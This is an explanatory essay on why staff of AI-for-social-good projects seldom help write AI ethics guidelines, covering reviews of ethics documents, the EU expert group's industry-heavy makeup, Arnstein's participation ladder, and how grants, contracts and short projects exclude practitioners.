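# Why AI for social good practitioners rarely shape AI ethics documents, and what participatory alternatives have shown

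## AI ethics documents and AI for social good

An AI ethics document is a published code, or a set of principles or guidelines, on how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. Such documents usually have no legal force. Examples include Google's AI principles and the Toronto Declaration from the human rights groups Access Now and Amnesty International. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a global document, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2021. The OECD's 2026 entry on the *Recommendation* lists its implementation as voluntary.

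AI for social good (AI4SG) covers research and projects that apply AI to problems such as disease, poverty, disaster response or conservation. People who run these projects face the choices that ethics documents are supposed to guide. They must decide on a system's goal, its data and labels, the errors they will tolerate, the conditions of use, and whether to build it at all. These design decisions determine what a system does. If a principle, a nonprofit worker or a community the project serves has influenced a system, at least one design decision should have come out differently as a result.

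### The documents and their principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that were issued by institutions, referred to AI or something close to it in their title or description, and expressed a moral preference for a defined course of action. Of these, 88% appeared after 2016, in the roughly 28 months before the search closed on 23 April 2019. There were only a few forerunners, such as the principles of robotics that a British research council published in 2011. The count is a minimum, since the team read only five European languages and warned of a bias towards English. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 documents.

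Eleven principles recur in the 84.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What issuers gather under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explanation, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | absence of bias, equality, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | protection of personal information |
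| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, social good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trustworthy systems and developers |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | respect for human rights |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in every document, though the five most common each appear in more than half. Issuers that name the same principle may also mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers rarely define responsibility, and that they assign it to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. By fairness, some issuers mean the absence of bias or discrimination, while others mean fair access to AI's benefits or a right to appeal against a decision. The principles can also conflict. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but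 it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. The review found no agreement on which principle should give way in such a case, or on who should enforce any of them.

Only three of the 84 documents specifically target developers or designers. Another 24 address the issuer's own members or employees, some of whom presumably write software, and 13 name no audience.

### What counts as social good

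*How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) gives a working definition of AI for social good as the design, development and deployment of AI in ways that prevent, mitigate or resolve problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enable "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. This broad definition leaves open whose preferences count. Cowls and co-authors later added the condition that the system must not introduce new forms of harm or amplify existing inequities (quoted in Arora and Sarkar, *Interfacing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good (AI4SG) and Relational AI Ethics*).

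The same later work tied the field to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, on the grounds that governments had already agreed to them and that they set clear boundaries. Arora and Sarkar object that the goals are not binding and obscure real political conflict over what development should be. These points can both be right, because the goals are adequate for sorting projects by subject but don't show whether a given project benefits anyone.

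Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet also criticize the label in *'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?* They found no accepted definition in the literature, but note that many definitions describe systems whose intended beneficiaries generally do not pay for them. Unlike paying customers, dissatisfied welfare claimants cannot take their money elsewhere. The paper's main example is automated welfare administration, which governments present as a benefit to everyone. It reports that a man in India starved to death after a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food aid.

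More typical projects are smaller. Researchers have built models that predict septic shock, plan ranger patrols against poachers, and select homeless young people to receive HIV education and pass it on to others. How much good these projects do is uncertain. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) surveyed earlier research and found limited evidence of tangible benefits for the intended communities. They also noted that many projects end with a publication and are never deployed.

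### The partnership and the three groups in it

An AI for social good project usually involves four parties. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from community organisations about 14 projects and mapped the relations among these parties. A technology team from a university, company or fellowship programme builds the model. A community organisation, which may be a nonprofit, an international body or a government service, contributes knowledge of the problem and often the data. A funder pays for the project. The fourth party is the population the project aims to serve.

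In one of the 14 projects, a community organisation wanted help with incoming environmental complaints. It applied to a three-month summer programme, which matched it with data scientists and graduate students, and together they built a model that estimated how severe and how relevant each complaint was, for use by government workers. That one project contains three groups that arguments about AI ethics often run together:

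- Developers design and build the system. Here they are the data scientists and students.
- Staff of the organisations that use the system run it or act on its output. Here they are the government workers who read the complaints.
- Affected communities are the people about whom a system makes decisions, or whom it should help, whether or not they ever touch it. Here they include everyone who files a complaint.

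The word "practitioner" covers developers and organisation staff. It does not cover affected communities.

When a team reports that it listened to "stakeholders", the word can hide whether it heard from client organisations or end users, who may want different things. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers consulted client organisations in place of end users. Several of their own interviewees hoped that AI would cut their manual workload, a reasonable wish, but one that a farmer or refugee has no particular reason to share. Staff do not always agree with their employer either. One interviewee wanted a project to produce a proof of concept, while colleagues expected a finished tool that would turn uploaded documents into spreadsheets at the press of a button.

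In *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, Findlay and Seah (2020) complained that AI ethics had been promoted "with little input from AI practitioners themselves", even as social good projects multiplied. By practitioners they mainly meant designers and technicians, so their complaint barely covers nonprofit staff and doesn't cover the people served.

### Seven factors for social good projects

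General principles leave project teams with much to work out, and Floridi and colleagues tried to offer more practical guidance. They searched five databases between October 2018 and May 2019, gathered 27 projects, both successful and unsuccessful, and identified seven factors from them, each with a recommended practice.

1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment. Designers should state requirements, above all safety, in a form that a test could show to be unmet, then test in steps from the laboratory outwards. Developers of patrol software for wildlife rangers had assumed fairly flat ground, and incremental testing proved them wrong.
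2. Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors. If teachers know that a risk score leans heavily on mathematics grades, they can inflate the grades and make the risk seem to vanish.
3. Receiver-contextualised intervention, meaning advice that fits the person who gets it. Designers should consult users and the people affected, and respect users' right to ignore or modify what the system proposes. One system prompts people with cognitive disabilities to take medication, and if they decline, it prompts them again later.
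4. Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes. Officials at homeless shelters found a network diagram counter-intuitive as an explanation of why software had chosen certain young people for HIV education, so the researchers tested other ways to explain it.
5. Privacy protection and consent. A team that monitored hand-washing in hospitals gave up ordinary video for depth images, which hide identity.
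6. Situational fairness. Designers should remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, but keep them where inclusion or safety requires it. A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who said they were expecting a baby and ignored women who said the same.
7. Human-friendly semanticisation, an awkward name for leaving people to make sense of things themselves. Software can remind a patient with Alzheimer's disease to take a pill, which frees the carer for companionship.

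The list is more specific than "be transparent", and its third factor explicitly includes users and affected people in the design. Floridi and colleagues warn against using it as a checklist and say a designer should consider every factor in advance, dropping one only for a clear and morally defensible reason. The factors can also conflict. Concealing how inputs affect outputs makes a system harder to game, but it also makes flawed results harder for people to spot and override. Floridi and colleagues don't specify who has the standing to balance these factors.

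### One model, two thresholds

An invented example shows how much depends on that open question. A charity has a model that ranks 1,000 households by likely need, and 200 of them are in fact in need. The charity will help every household above a cut-off score and is considering two cut-offs.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Households flagged | 400 | 200 |
| In need and flagged | 180 | 140 |
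| In need and missed | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged but not in need | 220 | 60 |

With the looser threshold, the charity finds 90% of the households in need, but only 45% of those it flags need help. With the stricter one, both figures are 70%. Switching from the stricter threshold to the looser one means flagging 200 more households to find 40 more in need, or five more flagged for each additional one found.

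Suppose the charity has signed a document committing it to fairness. If fairness means helping everyone in need, the looser threshold is better, since it misses 20 households and the stricter one misses 60. If fairness means directing help to those who need it, the stricter threshold has the stronger case. With a fixed budget of $40,000 in equal grants, the looser threshold gives 400 households $100 each, and $18,000 of the total reaches households in need. The stricter one gives 200 households $200 each, and $28,000 reaches households in need. If fairness means consistency, both thresholds are fair, because each treats equal scores alike. The seven factors don't settle the choice either. Floridi and colleagues observe that needless interventions are often just as problematic as missed ones, which is sensible but doesn't specify how many of one should be accepted to avoid the other.

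A more specific principle, such as "Miss no more than one in ten households in need", could settle the choice in favor of the looser threshold. But whoever wrote "one in ten" would then have set the threshold without knowing this charity's budget or these households. Without such a principle, someone close to the project chooses the threshold and could sincerely call the result fair, whatever the reason for the choice. A developer may keep the software's default value. A manager may choose 200 because the charity has staff for 200 visits, or a funder may prefer 400 because it publishes the number of households reached in its annual report.

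### Arnstein's ladder

The households themselves might also have a say, and the standard vocabulary for how much comes from American city planning. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and was tired of euphemism when she wrote *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The paper defines participation as citizen power and ranks its forms by how far citizens determine the outcome.

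Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. She called the lowest two (manipulation and therapy) non-participation, because officials use them to engineer support or to "cure" people of their complaints. The next three (informing, consultation and placation) are forms of tokenism, in which citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain power at partnership, where they can negotiate. With delegated power they hold most of the decision-making seats, and with citizen control they manage the programme.

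In the charity's case, informing would mean a notice announcing the threshold. Consultation would mean a survey about it, and placation would mean a seat or two on an advisory panel. Under partnership, households and managers would have to agree on the threshold. Under delegated power, the households could outvote the managers, and under full control, the households would run the scheme.

Two of Arnstein's cases show why the rung alone is not enough to tell whether a decision changed. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that a mass meeting was "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands for and against items, such as a health clinic, in a proposal that residents had not helped draft. This is now called participation-washing, which means presenting consultation as shared power when it could not change any decision. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer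 education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the classes. This was also consultation, and it changed the programme, although the residents had no guarantee that it would.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The invented households illustrate the second point. The 140 households in need that clear both thresholds would get $200 each under the strict one and $100 under the loose one. Another 40 in need would get $100 under the loose threshold and nothing under the strict one. Even if all 180 had a vote, they would still have to argue about which threshold to use.

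## Who writes AI ethics documents

The charity's "one in ten" rule showed that people who draft principles can have some power over projects they never see. The organisation that commissions a document chooses who drafts it. Once they have written the text, outsiders may get to comment and somebody approves the final version, with different people involved at each step.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence went through all five steps in 2018 and 2019 to produce the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Its work is unusually well documented, partly because several members later complained in public.

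### Five steps in Brussels

The organisation that commissions an AI ethics document decides why it should exist, and often acts alone. Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, sort the possible motives into three pairs. An organisation may want to benefit society or to gain an advantage over rivals. It may want to plan its own work or to influence its surroundings, including the law. It may also want others to see it as responsible or as a leader in the field. These motives can mix, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart. Mexico's AI strategy presented the country as the first in Latin America to join an "elite club", while a Microsoft report argued that AI needed to mature before governments could write rules for it. An organisation that wants prestige or lighter regulation has little reason to ask a nonprofit's data analyst about past failures, though one that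 sincerely wants to do good has more.

The European Commission wanted ethics guidelines and advice on policy and investment. To choose the drafters, it published a *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, with a deadline of 9 April 2018. Individuals and almost any kind of organisation could apply, including companies, trade unions, religious bodies and research centres. A charity that used AI for disaster relief could therefore apply, but it would have to show relevant competence in AI or a related area and put forward someone with good English. Officials would also consider that person's "hierarchical level", which favoured directors over analysts. Members would attend four to seven meetings a year on Commission premises and do preparatory work in between. They would get travel expenses but no pay.

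The European Commission planned to appoint up to 30 members to its expert group on AI, but in June 2018 it appointed 52 (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, won one of the seats. It counted 30 men and 22 women in the group and put the number of applications at 500, so roughly one applicant in ten succeeded.

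In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2022) gave the European Parliament an official count of where the members in the group's final composition came from. EUobserver's news investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), provides another count.

| Sector | Breton | EUobserver |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 | 26 |
| Academia | 17 | 21 |
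| Civil society | 6 | 6 |
| Public bodies | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 56 |

The totals probably differ because some members left and others replaced them, though the two counts must also differ in how at least one public body was classified. In both counts, industry held 46% of the seats and civil society 11% or 12%. Industry's reach may have been greater than the sector labels suggest. EUobserver found that at least nine academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. One was Luciano Floridi, lead author of the seven factors for social good projects, who replied that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom.

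Thibault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that the process was not democratic and that members did not know the selection criteria. The call did list the criteria, but it set no quota for any sector. Internal documents that EUobserver obtained show that the Commission had at first planned for more civil society members and fewer corporate ones. Weber's confederation got in only after a subsidiary union gave up its place. Breton defended the group's makeup by saying that it also had to advise on policy and investment, which required companies of different types and sizes. That is a fair reason to include many companies in a group on investment, but a weaker one for having the same companies write the ethics guidelines.

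Drafting was the hardest step for outsiders to join. The Commission could invite experts on particular subjects, and observers could speak with the chair's permission, but observers could not vote or help formulate the group's advice. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group as independent, though formally it acted at the request of the Commission's digital department, which also appointed the chair on the group's recommendation.

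According to EUobserver's sources, Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines into the European ones, but other members refused. Industry had more success on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would prohibit outright. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger led the working group on them. By his account, the chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove any mention of "non-negotiable" uses, and industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. Red lines then disappeared from the agenda.

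The group's voting rules help explain how a minority could manage this. Members were to adopt texts by consensus or, if it came to a vote, by simple majority. Industry had 23 of the 50 seats in the final group, three short of a majority, so it could have lost a vote on red lines. But a walkout by nearly half the members would have been much harder to survive for a group that wanted a common text. The episode also mattered for practice because a red line is a rule about whether to build a system at all, which is the most basic design decision.

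The consultation was the easiest way for an AI for social good practitioner to take part. The call had scheduled a draft for summer 2018 and comments for the autumn, but the draft came out in December. Hughes-Jennett's *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that the final text followed on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation that drew more than 500 comments. People could also join the AI Alliance, an online forum the European Commission set up alongside the group, which grew to over 4,000 members.

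Hughes-Jennett writes that the guidelines "implement" the comments, but we can't infer from the number of comments how many sentences changed. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) reports that he commented on the draft in January and later helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, but none of that text reached the final version. A stranger using the online form was presumably even less likely to get a passage in than someone working directly with a member, though a modest correction may well have had a better chance than a contested passage.

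Approval was the last step, but it did not commit the European Commission to any specific follow-up, as the call for the expert group had stated. *EU Expert Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (CCIA, 2019) reports that the Commission launched a pilot phase after publication. The guidelines included an assessment list to help people judge their own AI systems. Practitioners could have helped test this list, but by then the group had fixed its seven requirements. When the Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, officials left out the requirement closest to the concerns of social good projects, environmental and social well-being, because they considered it "too vague for a legal act".

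Members disagreed about what they had produced. In a newspaper commentary (excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*), Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation thought the group's later recommendations on regulation had been watered down. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, then director of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, praised the group as very diverse. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024), a close reading of the guidelines from outside the group, concludes that the demands of the AI industry dominate the ethics in them. That conclusion is consistent with Metzinger's account, although a close reading cannot establish who was responsible for a given sentence.

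Later European rule-making followed a similar pattern. Thirteen appointed experts led the drafting of a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and more than 1,000 participants gave feedback, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The article also reports two campaign groups' claim that large companies had privileged access. One of those groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, also examined technical standards. Its *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reported that civil society held 9% of the places on the EU's AI standards committee, and that experts for corporate interests made up at least half the members of the national committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and chose what to count, but these shares are not far from the Commission's own figures for the expert group.

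### What the counts measure

The European guidelines are one of hundreds of AI ethics documents. For the rest, researchers have mostly had to rely on the information in each document about its origin, and the issuer is the easiest detail to extract.

Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight. Non-profits and professional associations issued seven each, alliances of companies four, and a federation of trade unions one. The United States and Britain together produced 34. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

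*Worldwide AI Ethics* reviewed a larger collection of documents but found a similar geographic imbalance. Although its team could read Spanish and Portuguese, only seven of its 200 documents came from Latin America and one from Africa, compared with 58 from the United States. The team attributed this in part to its decision to search for guidelines, since some African governments had focused on law, and 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had legislation on data protection and privacy. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, studied both the origins and the content of documents and found that voices from the Global South and alternative ethical approaches were largely absent. They argue that guidelines carry the values of the societies that write them and can conflict with values elsewhere. Many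 AI for social good projects run in the regions that issued very few documents, so their staff often work under principles written on another continent.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored 112 documents from 25 countries on how open their drafting was, which an issuer's name alone does not show. All the documents dated from January 2016 to July 2019 and were available in English. A document scored 1 ("closed") if a single organisation or a small committee wrote it, 2 ("semi-open") if several organisations or a moderate number of people did, and 3 ("participatory") if many people or multiple organisations took part, for example through workshops, public comment or repeated drafts. Two researchers coded each document separately and then reconciled their scores.

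| Sector | Documents | Semi-open or participatory | Mean ethics topics covered (of 25) | Mean length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54 | about three-quarters | 16.6 | 39 |
| NGO, including academic and professional bodies | 32 | similar to public | 15.5 | 46 |
| Private | 26 | about one-quarter | 12 | 14 |

Closed documents tended to cover fewer topics, though Schiff and colleagues consider the correlation inconclusive. Company documents were also much shorter, which could explain some of the difference.

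The score measures how many people and organisations took part, not what they do for a living. The Commission's guidelines count as participatory because they involved 52 experts and drew more than 500 public comments. If six engineers wrote their company's principles, the document would count as closed, even though all six were practitioners. A document's score therefore does not show whether practitioners influenced it.

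A separate content analysis of 47 major documents used a narrower measure and got lower figures. Only 38% of the documents (about 18) reported any engagement with stakeholders, 9% (about four) involved citizens, and 15% reported a method for arriving at their ethical norms. The figures in the table imply that roughly 60% of the 112 documents were at least semi-open, but both results can be right because several organisations can write a document together without consulting anybody else. Like Schiff and colleagues, the 47-document analysis found that companies were the least likely to engage others. It also found that documents with stakeholder engagement gave more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply. This does not prove that consultation caused the improvement, because organisations that consult may simply be more careful in general.

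By another measure, documents are fairly open about their origins. Knight's 2025 review, *Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development*, screened 592 items with a particular interest in education and kept 47 sets of guidelines, a different 47. Of these, 79% included some statement about their development, though such a statement can fall well short of a method for deriving norms. Knight looked for guidelines that support ethical judgement and left out codes that mainly list principles, so these should be the more practical documents. Even so, the evidence they discussed mostly concerned their content in general (69%). Far fewer discussed evidence about the specific setting in which people would use the guidance (23%) or about strategies for handling an ethical problem there (21%). Practitioners are an obvious source of these last two kinds of evidence.

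### The missing subject of the sentence

A document may give instructions to people who did not write it. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) examined how 87 operational guidelines assign such instructions. It used transitivity analysis, a linguistic method that identifies the action in a statement, who or what performs it, and who or what it affects. Across 6,935 statements, the study found 11 kinds of agent, most often deployers, developers and AI systems.

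The guidelines overwhelmingly left the ethical agency of developers and deployers implicit. In an invented example, "Bias should be minimised" states a duty without naming who must carry it out, whereas "The developer must compare error rates between men and women before release" names the developer. The study draws on a distinction from linguistics, in which an agent is backgrounded if readers can identify it from elsewhere in the text and suppressed if they cannot. It argues that guidelines are hard to put into practice partly because of how their writers think about who acts, and not only because of the later step from principle to practice.

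Suppose a guideline requires bias to be minimised without saying who should do it. In a partnership like the one that built the model for environmental complaints, the students can then assume that the agency will check the output, while the agency assumes that the students have already dealt with the bias. Someone who had worked on such a project might have asked the drafters which group they meant.

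Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* identifies the organisation as the party that should act. The country's Personal Data Protection Commission published the framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020 as voluntary guidance for private organisations that deploy AI. Jobin and colleagues list an earlier discussion paper by the Commission and mention Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. The framework covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people concerned. To set the level of human involvement, an organisation should consider how probable and how severe a harm would be, and then decide whether a person makes the final decision, supervises the system or stays out of it.

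The framework gives an organisation a usable way to reach a design decision, but an analyst inside the organisation appears mainly as someone to whom managers assign responsibilities and offer training. If the analyst thinks a harm is severe and the managers disagree, the framework gives the managers a procedure to follow but offers the analyst very little. This focus on managers is sensible because organisations can allocate money and staff, which an analyst usually cannot do. It still means that a document can be practical without treating practitioners as decision-makers.

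### How rare is "rarely"?

Findlay and Seah's complaint that AI ethics had developed with little input from practitioners is plausible in general, but these counts cannot confirm it for social good projects. The reviews sort documents by sector, country or type of issuer, and participants into stakeholders and citizens. A data scientist at a food bank might be counted under "NGO", under "stakeholder" or not at all. No count separates AI for social good practitioners from everyone else, so their absence is an inference, and its strength depends on which practitioners are meant.

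Some people who build AI have clearly helped write AI ethics documents, though mostly people from large firms and professional bodies, so the claim that developers in general are left out is weak. Google's representative on the European Commission's expert group, Jakob Uszkoreit, co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The OECD lists a design research lead from the Canadian company Element AI as a member of its AI expert group. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, companies that employ developers issued 19, and professional societies for computing and engineering issued several.

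Medicine is also a partial exception. The 84 documents include ones from the Royal College of Physicians, the American Medical Association and a group of radiology societies. Health is a central field for AI for social good, and these organizations' members are practitioners if they use AI systems at work. The exception is partial because a medical association is very different from a clinic trying out a model built elsewhere.

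The inference is strongest for nonprofit and aid staff. Jobin and colleagues' list contains no humanitarian agency or conservation charity. The nonprofits on it are mostly research and advocacy groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. On the Commission's expert group, AlgorithmWatch, the digital rights group Access Now, the consumer organisation and the trade unions all had reasons to speak for people AI affects, but none existed mainly to build or run AI systems for a social purpose.

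Schiff and colleagues relied only on the documents themselves and acknowledge that some may have involved more participation than they could see. *Worldwide AI Ethics* found no named authors in 132 of its 200 documents. In the 47-document analysis, about 29 reported no engagement. If half of those had involved consultation without mentioning it, the true share of documents with engagement would be close to 70% instead of 38%. The published figure is therefore a minimum, and how far it falls below the true share is unknown.

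The records are just as poor at showing influence. We know about Haggstrom's unsuccessful passage because he wrote a blog post about it. If a relief worker's comment changed a sentence in the same guidelines, people outside the group may never have heard of it.

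## How funding, contracts and rank keep practitioners out

An unpaid seat on a body like the European Commission's expert group takes up staff time. If each of seven meetings a year takes three working days, counting travel and preparation, a member spends 21 days on them, or about a tenth of a working year. A large company can spare that time, but a charity with one data analyst probably can't, especially if a donor funds that analyst for a particular project, which would then run late.

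### What the grants pay for

In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin and colleagues studied what donors ask for. They collected funding documents, mainly by searching the web as an applicant would, and kept 35 from 2017 to 2025 (19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements). The 23 funders included governments, foundations, nonprofits and technology companies, and the programmes were worth about $410 million. All the funders were headquartered in the Global North, although many wanted projects in Africa and other parts of the Global South.

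Two of the researchers first read three documents separately and compared notes to decide what to look for. One of them then coded all 35 documents, a colleague reviewed the codes for each, and the whole team grouped the codes into themes along a spectrum. Funders at the "techno-centric" end put technical capacity first and tend to assume that AI will help, while those at the "balanced" end also want applicants to understand the problem and the people who live with it.

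This kind of coding is interpretive. The team did not use a fixed codebook, score agreement between coders or count how many documents leaned each way. It also started from the premise that AI for social good partnerships involve power imbalances. The analysis supports the claim that several funders favoured technical capacity over knowledge of the setting, but it doesn't establish whether most did. The documents also don't show which applicants the funders chose.

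UNICEF's Innovation Fund sought for-profit technology start-ups with a working prototype, and did not mention any need to involve communities or specialists in the problem in its call. Google's AI Impact Challenge did ask applicants to identify partners and domain experts, but for implementation, when a team has already settled the goal and the data. Funders that expected community involvement mostly meant consultation late in the project.

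Other funders asked for more. Science Foundation Ireland required each team to include a "societal impact champion" who would help choose the problem as well as advise on the solution. For its mental health data prize in Africa, the Wellcome Trust required teams to include people with lived experience of mental health problems, though community engagement counted for only 10% of an application's score.

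Funders' requests on ethics varied just as widely. In an earlier round of the same prize, for Britain and South Africa, Wellcome told applicants to address data quality, bias and ethics. A call on maternal and reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa came with a reading list, and its application form had a section on responsible AI that covered gender equality and the handling of personal data. These funders wanted applicants to apply existing ethical guidance. Lin and colleagues describe no call that asked grantees to report which guidance had failed in use, so a project's staff could follow every instruction without ever contributing to the next set of principles.

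The form of a grant can also affect who speaks for a project afterwards. Several funding calls allowed only one organisation to receive the money, and the one with the AI expertise was often better placed to apply. Its partners could usually join as subcontractors. If a university holds the grant and a clinic is its subcontractor, the university is more likely to write the paper and be invited to a policy workshop. The clinic's staff may know more about how the system failed when the clinic was busy, but they have no budget for explaining it.

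### A separate fund for AI ethics

AI ethics has had its own philanthropic funding. In 2017, donors gave $26 million to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The investment group Luminate and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million. By 2022 the initiative had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees. Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the initiative for the foundation that managed the money, using more than 200 documents, a survey of grantees and 30 interviews.

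The initiative deliberately avoided a formal selection process so that it could decide quickly. It gave out money in three ways:

| Route | Awards | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the Harvard and MIT centres | 5 | $14.5 million | 62% |
| Grants to organisations found through the director's and the two centres' networks | 29 | $8.1 million | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

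An aid agency or food bank had little chance of a grant unless someone at Harvard or MIT knew of it. The only open call, which was about news, distributed 3% of the money. Academic institutions received 80%, and only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

The two centres had set out to close a gap between people who knew how to build AI and people who understood its social, legal and ethical effects. They also worried that a small group of experts knew far more than the public. A nurse who runs a prediction model on a ward does not fit well into either description, because she did not build the model but is better informed about it than most of the public.

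The grants helped produce ethics documents. The rights group Access Now, which also sat on the European Commission's expert group, told the evaluators that its grants covered its work on the Toronto Declaration. The Berkman Klein Center reported that its guidance to the OECD's expert group led to AI principles that 42 countries adopted. These are grantees' own accounts, and the link to the OECD principles is especially tentative because many other people advised that group. But they show how the process can work. A donor pays for someone's time, that person joins an expert group or drafts a declaration, and the text reflects what the person knows.

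Neither evaluation compared the two sets of grantees or traced who later drafted ethics documents, so it is unclear whether the two streams of money produced two communities, one that built projects and another that wrote principles. There was some overlap. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, received money from the ethics initiative and also ran its own awards for AI and environmental justice, which are among Lin and colleagues' 35 documents. The ethics initiative also helped to build or improve 21 AI products for the public good, many of them for fact-checking or for opening up large sets of documents. Its grantees therefore included practitioners, though mainly ones who worked with journalists and researchers.

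What funders paid for explains the absence of AI for social good from ethics documents better than a lack of money alone, because the field had money. Its funders mostly paid for systems and research results, while the ethics initiative paid for research, meetings and advice to policymakers. Someone on a grant for systems or research results would have had to do the ethics work in their spare time.

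### Short projects and closed contracts

The programmes in Lin and colleagues' collection lasted from three months to five years, with a median of 18 months. Few provided for the period after deployment. The Canadian and Swedish development agencies, for example, expected teams in their climate programme to find their own money to keep a system running.

Much of what practitioners could teach people who write ethics documents emerges only once a system is in regular use. Suppose a team on an 18-month grant spends six months getting access to data, eight building a model and four testing it. Caseworkers start to rely on the model in month 19, and in month 24 they notice that it keeps missing families who have moved house. By then the developers have probably started on another grant. The caseworkers know about the error but may not know why it happens, and nobody has paid either group to write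 it up. Developers have also said in workshops that deadlines limit the time they have for ethics work during a project.

Contracts with suppliers can leave staff with no part in design. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 people at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations, held between March and May 2025. Nine described considerable dependence on outside AI companies. Three of those nine said that donors' procurement rules and a lack of in-house expertise kept them from exploring alternatives. High prices also lead organisations to use ordinary consumer tools. A nonprofit that buys a finished product can still choose when to use it, but the supplier has already chosen the training data and most of the error thresholds. Its staff then have made fewer design decisions they can draw on when asked what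 a good principle would be.

Confidentiality agreements hide some of outsiders' influence. Grantees of the ethics initiative told Etulain and colleagues that these agreements, or the fear of losing access to a company, stopped them from reporting changes they had helped bring about. The Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado said that technology companies had contacted it after its investigations, but it could not name them. This secrecy limits the evidence of participation more than participation itself, so public records probably understate how often companies listen.

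Aid cuts have made this worse by removing people who know the data firsthand. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to Data Availability on HDX in 2025*, some networks of enumerators (the people who collect survey data) and local informants have disbanded after many years. The UN's migration agency expected to collect data in only four or five places in Somalia in 2026, after covering the whole country in 2024. Most enumerators don't run AI systems, but they know which villages were too dangerous to visit and which answers people gave because they hoped for food. A developer who downloads the dataset may have no other way to learn this.

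### Staff who use AI and managers who answer for it

Many nonprofits have no one whose job includes responding to a consultation on AI. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 917 nonprofit leaders and staff by Bridgespan, a social-sector consultancy, and NTEN, a nonprofit technology network. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 57% said their organisation had not named a group to oversee AI, and 69% reported no AI-related funding. Only 38% had written guidance on safe and responsible use. More respondents named lack of staff capacity or time to learn as a major barrier to adoption (34%) than named cost (27%).

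These figures may well make the sector look better than it is. The invitation to take part in NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026) was open to anyone working in a nonprofit and asked others to forward it through their networks, so people with an interest in AI and half an hour to spare were presumably more likely to respond.

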